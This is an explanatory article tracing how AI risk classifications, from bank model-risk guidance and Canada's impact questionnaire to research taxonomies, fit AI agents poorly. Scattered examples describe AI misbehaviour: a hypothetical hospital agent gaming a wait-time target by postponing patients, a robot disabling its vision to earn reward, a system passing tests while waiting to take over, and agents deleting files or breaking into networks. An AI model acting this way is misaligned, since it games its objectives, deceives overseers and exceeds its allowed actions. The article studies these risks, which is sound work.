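# How AI risk classification schemes have aged as AI capabilities changed

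## What risk classifications do and the ways they go out of date

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk classification sorts AI systems, or the harms they can do, into groups so that people can compare, regulate or manage them. Companies, governments, researchers and AI developers have written such schemes since the 2010s. Some only list harms. Others rank systems by danger and attach legal duties to each rank, or set a level of ability beyond which a developer must add protections. Their writers worked from the AI they knew, so the schemes have often been revised as the technology changed. In 2015, "AI" in an office usually meant software that scored or sorted something, but by 2026 it also meant software that writes reports, books flights and changes the company's code.

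### What people use them for

Classification has its most consequential use in law, where a regulator who wants to put heavy obligations on some systems and light ones on others needs a way to tell them apart. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the task as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. It gives the example of United States labour law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. Under the European Union's AI Act, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

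Classifications also help people plan tests, because a team that attacks its own product before launch, or audits it afterwards, needs a list of things to look for. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, warn that a list made for a different setting can leave risks "unnamed and untracked". Some researchers have turned a classification directly into a test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes one example, AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests built on 314 risk types that its makers derived from policy documents.

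People who maintain incident databases sort past incidents into categories so that others can count and compare them. Officials also use categories to compare systems before anything goes wrong. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) summarises a framework for this from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An assessor describes each system along five dimensions: the people and planet it affects, its economic context, its data, its model, and its task and output.

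Disagreement between classifications matters more for some of these uses than for others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a database can hold several taxonomies at once, since each answers a different question, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause friction because a legal definition determines what somebody must do. A gap in a statute may mean that nobody has a duty to prevent the harm, while the same gap in a research list causes an analyst some confusion.

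### Taxonomies, tiers and thresholds

A taxonomy names kinds of risk without necessarily ranking them. The best-known current example is the domain taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents this taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains include "False or misleading information" and "Environmental harm", with neither ranked above the other.

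A risk tier is a ranked level that carries duties for whatever falls into it. Commentators commonly describe the EU's AI Act, the usual example, as having four tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk). Software that filters job applications is in the high-risk tier.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule that ability out, although they had not shown that the models had it. Because such abilities are hard to measure, lawmakers have often instead used the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which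 is easier to count. The AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and a United States executive order under President Biden used 10^26.

### One hiring tool, sorted five ways

Schemes differ most in what they classify. For example, a vendor might use another company's language model to build a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and gives a recruiter a ranked shortlist.

Sorting by *use* means classifying a tool by what it is for. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems, *Annex III*, covers AI intended "for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", and the European Commission's *Employment* guidance includes CV-ranking tools in this category. The guidance treats two related products differently, though all three could run on the same model. An interview scheduler belongs to the recruitment area but is exempt from the high-risk duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program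 that helps a candidate tailor a CV falls outside the area because the candidate runs it and the employer doesn't control it.

Sorting by *model* means classifying the general-purpose model underneath the hiring tool, whatever the recruiter uses it for. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The AI Act defines it by its "significant generality" and its competence across many distinct tasks, as quoted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A model is only part of a finished system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, which adds a chat window, web access and other components. The line can be hard to draw in practice, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that blurring it leads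 to misplaced duties, duplicated work and gaps in enforcement. For example, if the hiring tool has a filter to hide applicants' names and the filter fails, it has to be clear whether the model's developer or the tool's vendor is responsible.

*Capability* is what the model can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. Ranking CVs would not cross a danger threshold, but the model underlying a hiring tool might cross one if it could also break into computer networks. Schwab and colleagues stress that nobody can see such abilities by examining a single application. Rules based on capability are still uncommon. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, none of which has a leading AI developer of its own, prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

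MIT's second taxonomy sorts risks by *cause*. An analyst records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Suppose the hiring tool has learned from past hires to mark women down, though nobody intended it to. The AI caused the harm unintentionally, but the timing calls for judgement because the bias entered during training and the rejections came after deployment. If a recruiter instead tells the tool to screen women out, the cause is human and intentional. Other cause-based schemes are coarser. *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter in CeSIA's online textbook, uses only misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and acknowledges that some cases blur the lines between them.

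A classification by *harm* puts both stories in the same category, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", because the women were rejected in both.

None of the five answers is wrong, and some databases use more than one. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from news reports, labels each incident with an EU risk level, a cause and one or more types of harm.

### From predicting to generating to acting

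Each of these units suits some kinds of AI better than others, and the kinds in common use have changed twice. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) describes a move from task-specific prediction to generating content and then to goal-directed action. The dates are rough and the stages overlap.

Until about 2022, most official schemes were written with predictive AI in mind, which took in data about a case and returned a score, a label or a recommendation, usually for one purpose.

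The second stage reached the public with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Systems now produced text, images and code on request, and one general-purpose model could serve thousands of products. *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* (2026), an advisory note from France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, says public debate began to focus on language models and chat assistants that same year. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the outputs listed in its definition of an AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Karathanasis on the AI Regulation website, explained that the word makes clear that generative systems are covered. He added that content is technically a subset of "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the old wording could perhaps have covered them too.

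The third stage, from roughly 2025, is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It is usually a general-purpose model with a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, plus the code that connects them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) illustrates the difference between generative systems and agents with travel planning. A generative system can draft an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans. Agents vary in agentic autonomy, the degree to which they choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

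An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone has looked at it, whereas a bad score or a false paragraph usually does damage when someone relies on it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 575,000 Reddit posts on AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that complaints about agents' privacy and security failures rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to their computer to find that an agent had deleted the entire home directory. Such posts show what people have begun to use and worry about, but not how often agents fail.

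The term "agentic AI" has no settled definition. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found persistent gaps and technical inaccuracies in how they define it.

### Five ways a scheme ages

A hypothetical hospital wrote a register of AI risks in 2018 and has used it ever since. Each of the hospital's problems has a real counterpart.

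The simplest problem is that *a risk has no category*. The register lists wrong diagnoses, biased triage and data leaks. If an agent that manages appointments moves forty patients to later dates to meet a target for the average wait, the clerk has no category to record it under. Rowe and colleagues found real cases of this problem when they compared the harms in the Reddit posts they studied with MIT's taxonomy. One was the grief people feel when a company discontinues their AI companion. MIT's taxonomy includes emotional dependence on AI, but it has no category for the loss of a companion.

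A scheme can also fail when *a catch-all absorbs too much*, meaning that a broad category takes in most of the cases the scheme has no specific place for. At the hospital, "other software fault" accounted for one report in thirty in 2018 and now accounts for two in three. The register looks complete, but a manager can no longer learn from it what is going wrong. La Malfa and colleagues measured something similar when they had 26 workers classify 130 risks from workplace agents under three taxonomies. With MIT's taxonomy, 52% of the answers went to a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The workers chose a category more than 96% of the time under all three taxonomies, so a count of unclassifiable cases would not have revealed this concentration. The 52% figure may not hold for other material, because the researchers were testing their own taxonomy against MIT's on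 the workplace risks theirs was built for.

In the third case, *the unit no longer fits the technology*. The hospital's register has one row per product, and each row states one purpose, such as "reads chest X-rays". Then the hospital buys access to a general-purpose model, and staff use it to draft letters, summarise scans and order supplies. A single row hides the differences between these uses, and a register with a row for every use would never be finished. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of this problem in the AI Act. A developer of a general-purpose model must document known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank's use of the model will differ between Frankfurt and London. As a result, the duties that apply to the model itself are generic.

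Thresholds have their own way of ageing: *a threshold is passed or stops discriminating*. The hospital requires an outside review of any system that can pass a medical licensing exam. In 2018 that caught nothing. By 2026 it catches every general chatbot, including the one that plans the canteen's menus, and the reviewers have no second line to tell them which systems deserve their time. (Passing a threshold is no fault in itself. A model reaches the line, the stronger safeguards come on, and the scheme has worked. The trouble starts when nearly everything has passed it.)

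A threshold can also fail by missing systems it should cover. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that developers can build a highly capable model while staying below a training-computation threshold in four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or giving a model more computing power while it answers. The last method matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after initial training and from computation at the time of use. The 10^25 threshold still separates large training runs from small ones, but it has become a weaker guide to which models are dangerous. *Beyond Training* would still keep such thresholds as a first screen.

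Finally, *a category is dropped or stops being useful*. The hospital deletes "biased triage" from its register to make room for agents, although the triage software is still running. It keeps "dictation errors", though nobody has filed a report under it in years. Among real schemes, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Its stated reason was a narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other assessments that cover the broader concerns, so the omission is not evidence that those harms had shrunk.

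### Risks nobody had named and risks left out

A scheme may lack a category because nobody had described the risk at the time, or because its writers left out a risk already described in print that they thought speculative, rare, outside their remit or someone else's job. Readers cannot tell which from the scheme's text. The only way to find out is to compare the date when the risk first appeared in the literature with the date when the writers finished their list.

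Rowe and colleagues' own taxonomy is a clear example of the second kind. It has no category for the welfare of AI systems or for the concentration of power. Some of their posts raise such topics, but too few to justify a category.

The distinction matters most for loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues trace MIT's taxonomy of causes back to a classification of "pathways to dangerous AI" that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, before most of the official schemes existed. If a later scheme has no place for systems that act against their users' wishes, it is hard to explain the gap by saying that nobody could have known, although a particular drafter may not have read the literature. The remedies differ too. Better incident reporting can reveal an unnamed risk, but it does much less for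 a risk that the drafters knew about and excluded, because somebody then has to reopen that decision.

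## Company and government frameworks for decision models, 2011 to 2020

Bank supervisors were writing about unreliable models well before most companies had an AI policy. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance that bankers call SR 11-7, its number in the Federal Reserve's series of letters. It dealt with the calculations banks use to approve loans, value assets and decide how much capital to hold. The predictive AI that companies and governments bought in the late 2010s did a similar job, and the frameworks written for it covered many of the same questions.

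### The bank guidance and its replacement

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be opinions, as long as the output is quantitative. Another supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) divides a model into three components, which bring in data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and report the estimates in a form managers can use. People then decide what to do about the report.

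Supervisors used "model risk" to mean the harm that can follow when people make decisions using wrong or misused outputs. They gave two main causes. The model may contain errors, for instance because its developers used poor data, or the bank may use a sound model in the wrong place, such as scoring small businesses with a model built for salaried borrowers. The FDIC text adds that a bank can do this on purpose, by applying an old model to a new product, or without noticing, because its customers have changed their behaviour. The main remedy was "effective challenge", or criticism by informed people who have no stake in the model and enough standing to get it changed. Supervisors also expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, review each at least once a year, and check purchased models as well as their own.

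Companies had good reason to borrow this guidance for machine learning. Its definition names no particular technique, so it covers both a neural network that estimates the chance of default and a simple regression. The guidance also gave managers a working routine when most statements on AI ethics offered only principles. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks' service providers also relied on it heavily.

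Language models fit the 2011 guidance less well. A system that drafts a loan memo produces text, so a strict reader could conclude that it is not a model. The guidance left "more qualitative approaches" outside its scope, though a footnote still told banks to control them rigorously. As late as October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) was asking the federal government to clarify how the guidance applied to banks, non-banks and their suppliers when they use AI.

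The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Older kinds of AI remain in scope, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to work out suitable controls for these models.

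For example, a bank might have a model that scores payments for fraud and an agent that freezes accounts when the score is high. The new guidance covers the model in detail but leaves the agent to the bank's own judgement, even though the agent can lock customers out of their money. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article from June 2026, defends the omission, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and notes that banks' other obligations still apply. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Later that year, it gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems (OCC, 2026).

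### Company lists and the Turing guide

By 2019 consultants were selling advice on AI risk to companies in every industry. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, built its *Practical Guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) around five dimensions: governance, ethics and regulation, interpretability and explainability, robustness and security, and bias and fairness. These are things a company has to manage well, and they name harms only indirectly. PwC also grouped risks as performance, security, control, enterprise, economic and societal. The control category included a lack of human agency and the problem of detecting "rogue" AI. So by 2019 a corporate document included the risk that a system might escape its owner's control, although PwC did not make it one of the five dimensions.

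McKinsey, another consulting firm, sorted risks by where things go wrong. In *Confronting the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Benjamin Cheatham, Kia Javanmardian and Hamid Samandari named five sources of trouble:

- data difficulties, such as a patient's name left in a supposedly anonymous medical record
- technology troubles, such as a data feed that silently drops some customers' trades
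- security snags, such as criminals using stolen data to invent identities
- models misbehaving, mainly through biased or unstable results
- interaction issues between people and machines

The last of these comes closest to the problems of agents. One of its examples is an operator of heavy machinery who fails to overrule an automated system in time because they are distracted. McKinsey's framework recognizes that a system can act in the world, but it assumes that a person is beside the system and can take over.

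The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a guide for public bodies by the ethicist David Leslie in the same year. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019) classifies risks by harm and lists six: bias and discrimination; denial of individual autonomy, recourse and rights; outcomes that nobody can explain or justify; invasions of privacy; isolation and the weakening of social connection; and unreliable, unsafe or poor-quality outcomes. The second is particularly relevant to government, because someone turned down by an official on a computer's advice needs to know whom to hold responsible.

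Leslie also went further than the two firms on systems that act. In his pages on safety, he discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and warns that such a system may do harm while pursuing the goal its designers set. But he treats this as one of several technical hazards, alongside changing data and deliberate tampering. In the list of six harms, it would presumably count as an unsafe outcome, as would a faulty risk score.

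### Singapore's matrix and Germany's pyramid

A manager can't tell from any of these lists which systems need the most care. Governments tried to address this by grading systems, usually by how much harm a bad decision could do.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* in January 2019 and a second edition in January 2020. A company using the framework decides what would count as harm in its own case and rates the likelihood and severity of that harm as high or low in a two-by-two matrix. It then picks one of three degrees of human involvement. With a *human in the loop*, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a *human over the loop*, the system runs by itself while a person supervises and can take over. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody intervenes in individual decisions.

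The framework's example of the last is an online shop's product recommendations, because a poor suggestion does the shopper little harm however often it happens. A company ranking job applicants would probably get a different result, since the harm is a lost job and nobody may ever find the mistake. Applying the matrix takes judgment, so two companies with the same tool could reach different answers.

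In the second edition, Singapore also told companies to consider whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical. In high-speed financial trading, for instance, a person can't approve each order. This is a serious problem for the whole method, because the fastest systems may be the ones whose mistakes do the most harm. The framework didn't solve this problem, and Singapore eventually wrote a separate framework for agents.

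Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of experts appointed by the federal government, proposed five levels in its *Opinion* of October 2019. The commission graded a system by the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause, and attached stronger measures to each level:

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, later checks |
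| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before use may be added |
| 4 | Serious | Continuous supervision through a live connection to the regulator may be added |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

The commission drew this as a pyramid because it expected most systems to fall into the lowest level. One of its examples for that level was the software in a drinks machine. The European Union's later tiers form a similar pyramid.

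The commission also classified decisions by how much the algorithm contributes. A person may use the output as information, a person may have so little room to depart from it that they decide in name only, or the system may trigger the consequence automatically. The second case is a useful addition to Singapore's scheme, which counts an official who approves every recommendation as a human in the loop. But all three cases concern who makes a decision, and none describes an agent.

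### Canada's questionnaire

Canada applied the same idea through a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete when they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, describes these in its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish the final result before the system goes into production.

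*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper, proposed the assessment tool partly in response to public mistrust. It cites a poll in which only 30% of Canadians accepted the use of algorithms to decide who gets government support such as employment insurance.

According to the current Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, scoring works as follows:

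1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. It answers 41 questions about its precautions, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. It divides the result by the maximum raw score to get a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

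The level then determines some of the department's duties, including what kind of outside review it needs and how much a person must be involved. Other duties, such as consulting lawyers and monitoring results, apply at every level.

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. A team that understands its system poorly can therefore get a lower risk rating than one that has found problems in its system.

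### A benefits model with 30 points

The employment insurance programme has published a real assessment, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. When new information arrives about a claim, staff may need to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 such jobs come in each year. The department trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the "no change" cases and send officers the others. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the points for every answer:

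| Answers that scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Partial automation (2), reversible effects (1), brief effects (1) | 4 |
| "Little to no impact" on rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment (1 each) | 5 |
| Uses personal information (4), in decisions about those people (2), with a low security classification (1) | 7 |
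| Several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), who controls and collects the data (3) | 11 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The department used an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points. The department's 30 points were 24% of that maximum, which matches its published result of Level I. It earned 29 of the 46 points for precautions, or 63%, which was too few for a deduction. Public Services and Procurement Canada earned 38 precaution points for another system, which cut its raw score from 54 to 46, but the system would have been at Level II either way.

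At Level I, the benefits model needed no peer review or public notice and could make decisions without direct human involvement. Three more points would have put it in Level II, and some of the answers that kept it in Level I are debatable. The department answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, though they were people claiming unemployment benefits. It reported 90% accuracy in identifying the "no change" cases and described the worst case as missing somebody who was owed more money, but still chose "little to no impact" on economic interests. It did plan for staff to make random checks and for officers to recalculate if a claimant asked about their file.

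The version of the form also mattered. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a similar employment insurance model received only 27 points but was rated Level II, apparently because it was scored on an earlier form with fewer available points. It therefore needed a review by an outside expert and a plain-language public notice. The percentage score depends on how many questions officials have added to the form.

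### If the benefits model were an agent

If the department replaced the random forest with an agent, the agent could read a claim, write to an employer for a missing record, correct the file and change the payment without anyone approving each step. The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) would capture some of the difference.

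The clearest item on the form is the choice between "partial automation", in which the system helps an officer, and "full automation", in which it makes the administrative decision. The agent changes payments, so the department should choose full automation. It should also answer "yes" to the question of whether the system exercises judgement or discretion. The answers about reversibility and economic effects could raise the score further if the agent can stop somebody's income.

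Other questions on the form sound relevant but would miss the change. One is whether the system connects to other IT systems. The random forest already scored four points for that, and the agent would score the same, although the agent can alter records as well as read them. Another is whether the system will do something that people don't currently do. The answer is "no", because officers already write to employers and correct files. A third is whether the algorithm will go on learning in use. An agent's model may stay fixed while the agent's behaviour changes because somebody has given it a new tool.

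The form's list of capabilities includes workflow automation and systems that "in some cases trigger specific actions". But in the 126-point version, the section on the system carried no points, so a department could tick those boxes without affecting its score. The current version gives that section up to 17 points and the data section up to 55, the most of any section. This weighting suits software built mainly on personal records, but an agent with little personal data and wide permissions could score low on a large part of the form.

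There is nothing about the tools an agent may use, how many steps it can take between approvals, or whether staff can stop it halfway through a task. The benefits model earned two points for precautions because officers could override its decisions. The 2025 text has a question about whether the department logs overrides, but it no longer has one directly about whether overrides are possible.

Some of the vocabulary also comes from an earlier period. The 2025 text gives naïve Bayes, a decades-old method of sorting data into classes, as an example of a "generative" model. That is correct in the older statistical sense, but most officials would now mean something else by the word. On the list of capabilities, "content generation" includes categorising and triaging data, and the benefits department ticked it for a random forest that does not produce text.

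### One model, one decision, one known use

These frameworks all assumed that one model would inform one decision, for a purpose its owner could describe in advance. The questionnaire is the most detailed example. Under the FDIC text, developers should begin with "a clear statement of purpose". Using Singapore's matrix means estimating the probability of a particular harm, and departments filling in Canada's form have to name the administrative decision. A department can do all this for a model that sorts insurance claims, but can hardly do it for a general-purpose assistant.

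The familiar categories of AI risk make most sense in that setting. When a model scores a woman's claim for benefits, she may ask whether it treats people like her unfairly (bias), what data it has about her (privacy), whether somebody could tamper with it (security), why it gave that answer (explainability) and who will correct a mistake (accountability). The bank guidance had already covered parts of the last two, since it required clear roles and enough documentation for an outsider to understand the model. It covered bias much less. The consequences it listed were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, all of which fall on the bank. The frameworks of the late 2010s improved on this by focusing on the person affected by the decision.

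All five questions still matter for the agent, but some become harder to answer. An explanation of the final payment may leave out the email to the employer that caused the error. Accountability may be split between the department, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model. It is also hard to know in advance which personal data the agent will need, because it decides which files to open.

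The writers had noticed parts of this. SR 11-7 told banks to consider risks that arise when models depend on one another, and PwC and Leslie both mentioned systems that might pursue the wrong ends. So ignorance doesn't fully explain why agents fit these schemes badly. More likely, the writers gave most of their space to biased or badly tested scores because those were the immediate problem for the organisations they were writing for.

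The frameworks' practice of grading systems by consequences has aged better than their assumptions about the technology. Severity and reversibility apply to an agent that stops a payment just as they do to a model that recommends stopping it. Canada requires departments to update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* describes a review of the rules every two years. An early version of the assessment, preserved in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions, compared with 106 today. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge call it a work in progress and have changed the scoring as well as the questions.

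The bank guidance has lasted longest for the systems it was written about. The 2026 text still warns that a sound model becomes risky when a bank misuses it, and calls for effective challenge and for banks to look at their models together as well as one at a time.

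## Research taxonomies and what they foresaw, 2016 to 2026

While banks and governments were grading decision models, other people, mostly computer scientists, were listing the risks of machines that act. Their lists imposed no legal duties, but each has a date, so readers can check whether official schemes left out agents because nobody had thought of them.

### Eight ways for a system to become dangerous

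Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted the ways in which an AI system could become dangerous by timing and by cause. (He posted the paper in November 2015 and published it formally in 2016.) The danger can arise before or after deployment. Its cause can be external, which he divided into deliberate acts, mistakes and the system's surroundings, or internal, meaning that the system changes itself. Together these give eight pathways:

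| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An insider sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system, so that it tries to increase cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers run a program they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
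| Independently | A self-improving system develops aims of its own | The system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

The bottom row covers much of what later schemes call loss of control. Yampolskiy thought a self-aware machine rebelling was probably the least likely path to dangerous AI, and he worried most about people who build harmful AI deliberately.

Other parts of the grid have been less useful. It covers AI received from space, which has not happened yet, and Yampolskiy acknowledged that the line between "before" and "after" blurs when a system keeps changing itself. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024), from MIT, found the grid simple enough to use as the starting point for its taxonomy of causes.

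### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted problems that engineers could start testing at once. They thought talk of superintelligent machines often became too speculative to be useful, so they wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Their running example was an office cleaning robot with five problems:

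- *Negative side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: its designers reward it for finding no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- *Safe exploration*: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
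- *Distributional shift*: it learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

This list fits the agents of 2026 surprisingly well. The hypothetical hospital agent that postponed appointments to meet its target was hacking its reward. The deletion of a Reddit user's home directory by an agent may have been a side effect, although the user's post can't establish the cause.

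Amodei and colleagues expected such accidents to matter more in future, partly because systems were becoming more autonomous. They wrote that a system that only makes recommendations usually has limited power to do harm, whereas people may be unable to correct a system that controls an industrial process directly. They published this distinction between decision models and agents two and a half years before Singapore's first framework.

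"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had less success in measuring how much power a system has. It suggested that designers could discourage a robot from getting into positions where it might do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure, empowerment, captures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit of empowerment because it has only two settings. Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness in how it scores links to other IT systems.

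### Attacks by people

Yampolskiy and Amodei were both among the 26 authors of a 2018 report on deliberate harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, divided the threats into three areas of security:

- *Digital*: automated hacking, personalised scam emails, and synthetic speech used to impersonate someone.
- *Physical*: attacks with drones, or tampering that makes self-driving cars crash.
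- *Political*: mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated videos.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make some new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

The three areas have lasted because they describe what an attacker damages, whatever the tool. A scam email written by a large language model belongs under digital security, though no such model was on sale in 2018. But the scheme covers only cases with an attacker. If an AI agent breaks into a computer network as a shortcut to some harmless goal, the case falls outside the scheme because no person intended the break-in. Brundage and colleagues explicitly left unintended harm to other researchers. They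 also excluded mass unemployment and races between competitors, though they called the dangers of such races real and urgent.

### DeepMind's 21 risks of language models

By 2021 the AI systems attracting the most interest generated text, and researchers turned to the harms it could cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

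| Area | Number of risks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model works less well for some social groups |
| Information hazards | 3 | It reveals private data from its training material |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | It gives false medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | It helps someone write code for a cyberattack |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Users rely too much on a chatbot that seems human |
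| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | It produces cheap substitutes for artists' work |

The 2021 taxonomy labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether there was already evidence of it. This let the researchers include a risk without claiming to know how serious it was. All four malicious uses were labelled "anticipated". A year later, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) renamed two of the areas and moved disinformation to "observed". The researchers said they expected other risks to follow. Both versions cite the same college student, who had made headlines by using the language model GPT-3 to write convincing fake news, so the new label reflects a change in the researchers' judgement at least as much as new evidence.

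The 2021 version of the taxonomy focused on language and excluded models that combine it with vision or robotics. It also excluded harms that depend on a particular application, risks that depend on abilities several years away, and harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. The appendix defines "language agents" as systems restricted to "natural language text-output", so an agent under that definition can recommend deleting a folder but can't delete it.

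The researchers knew of systems that did more. In 2022 they discussed WebGPT, an experimental model that searched the internet and cited what it found, as a possible remedy for false statements. A year later another group used it as an example of growing agency.

According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), the MIT team built its domain taxonomy by adding a seventh area, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", to DeepMind's six. That domain served as a catch-all when La Malfa and colleagues had workers classify the risks of workplace agents.

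### Three answers in 2023

Three groups tried to fill the gap within five months of one another, each with a different unit of classification.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, started in February with the system itself. They thought it unhelpful to argue about whether a program is or isn't an agent, so they named four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

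- *Underspecification*: it can reach a goal without being told how.
- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

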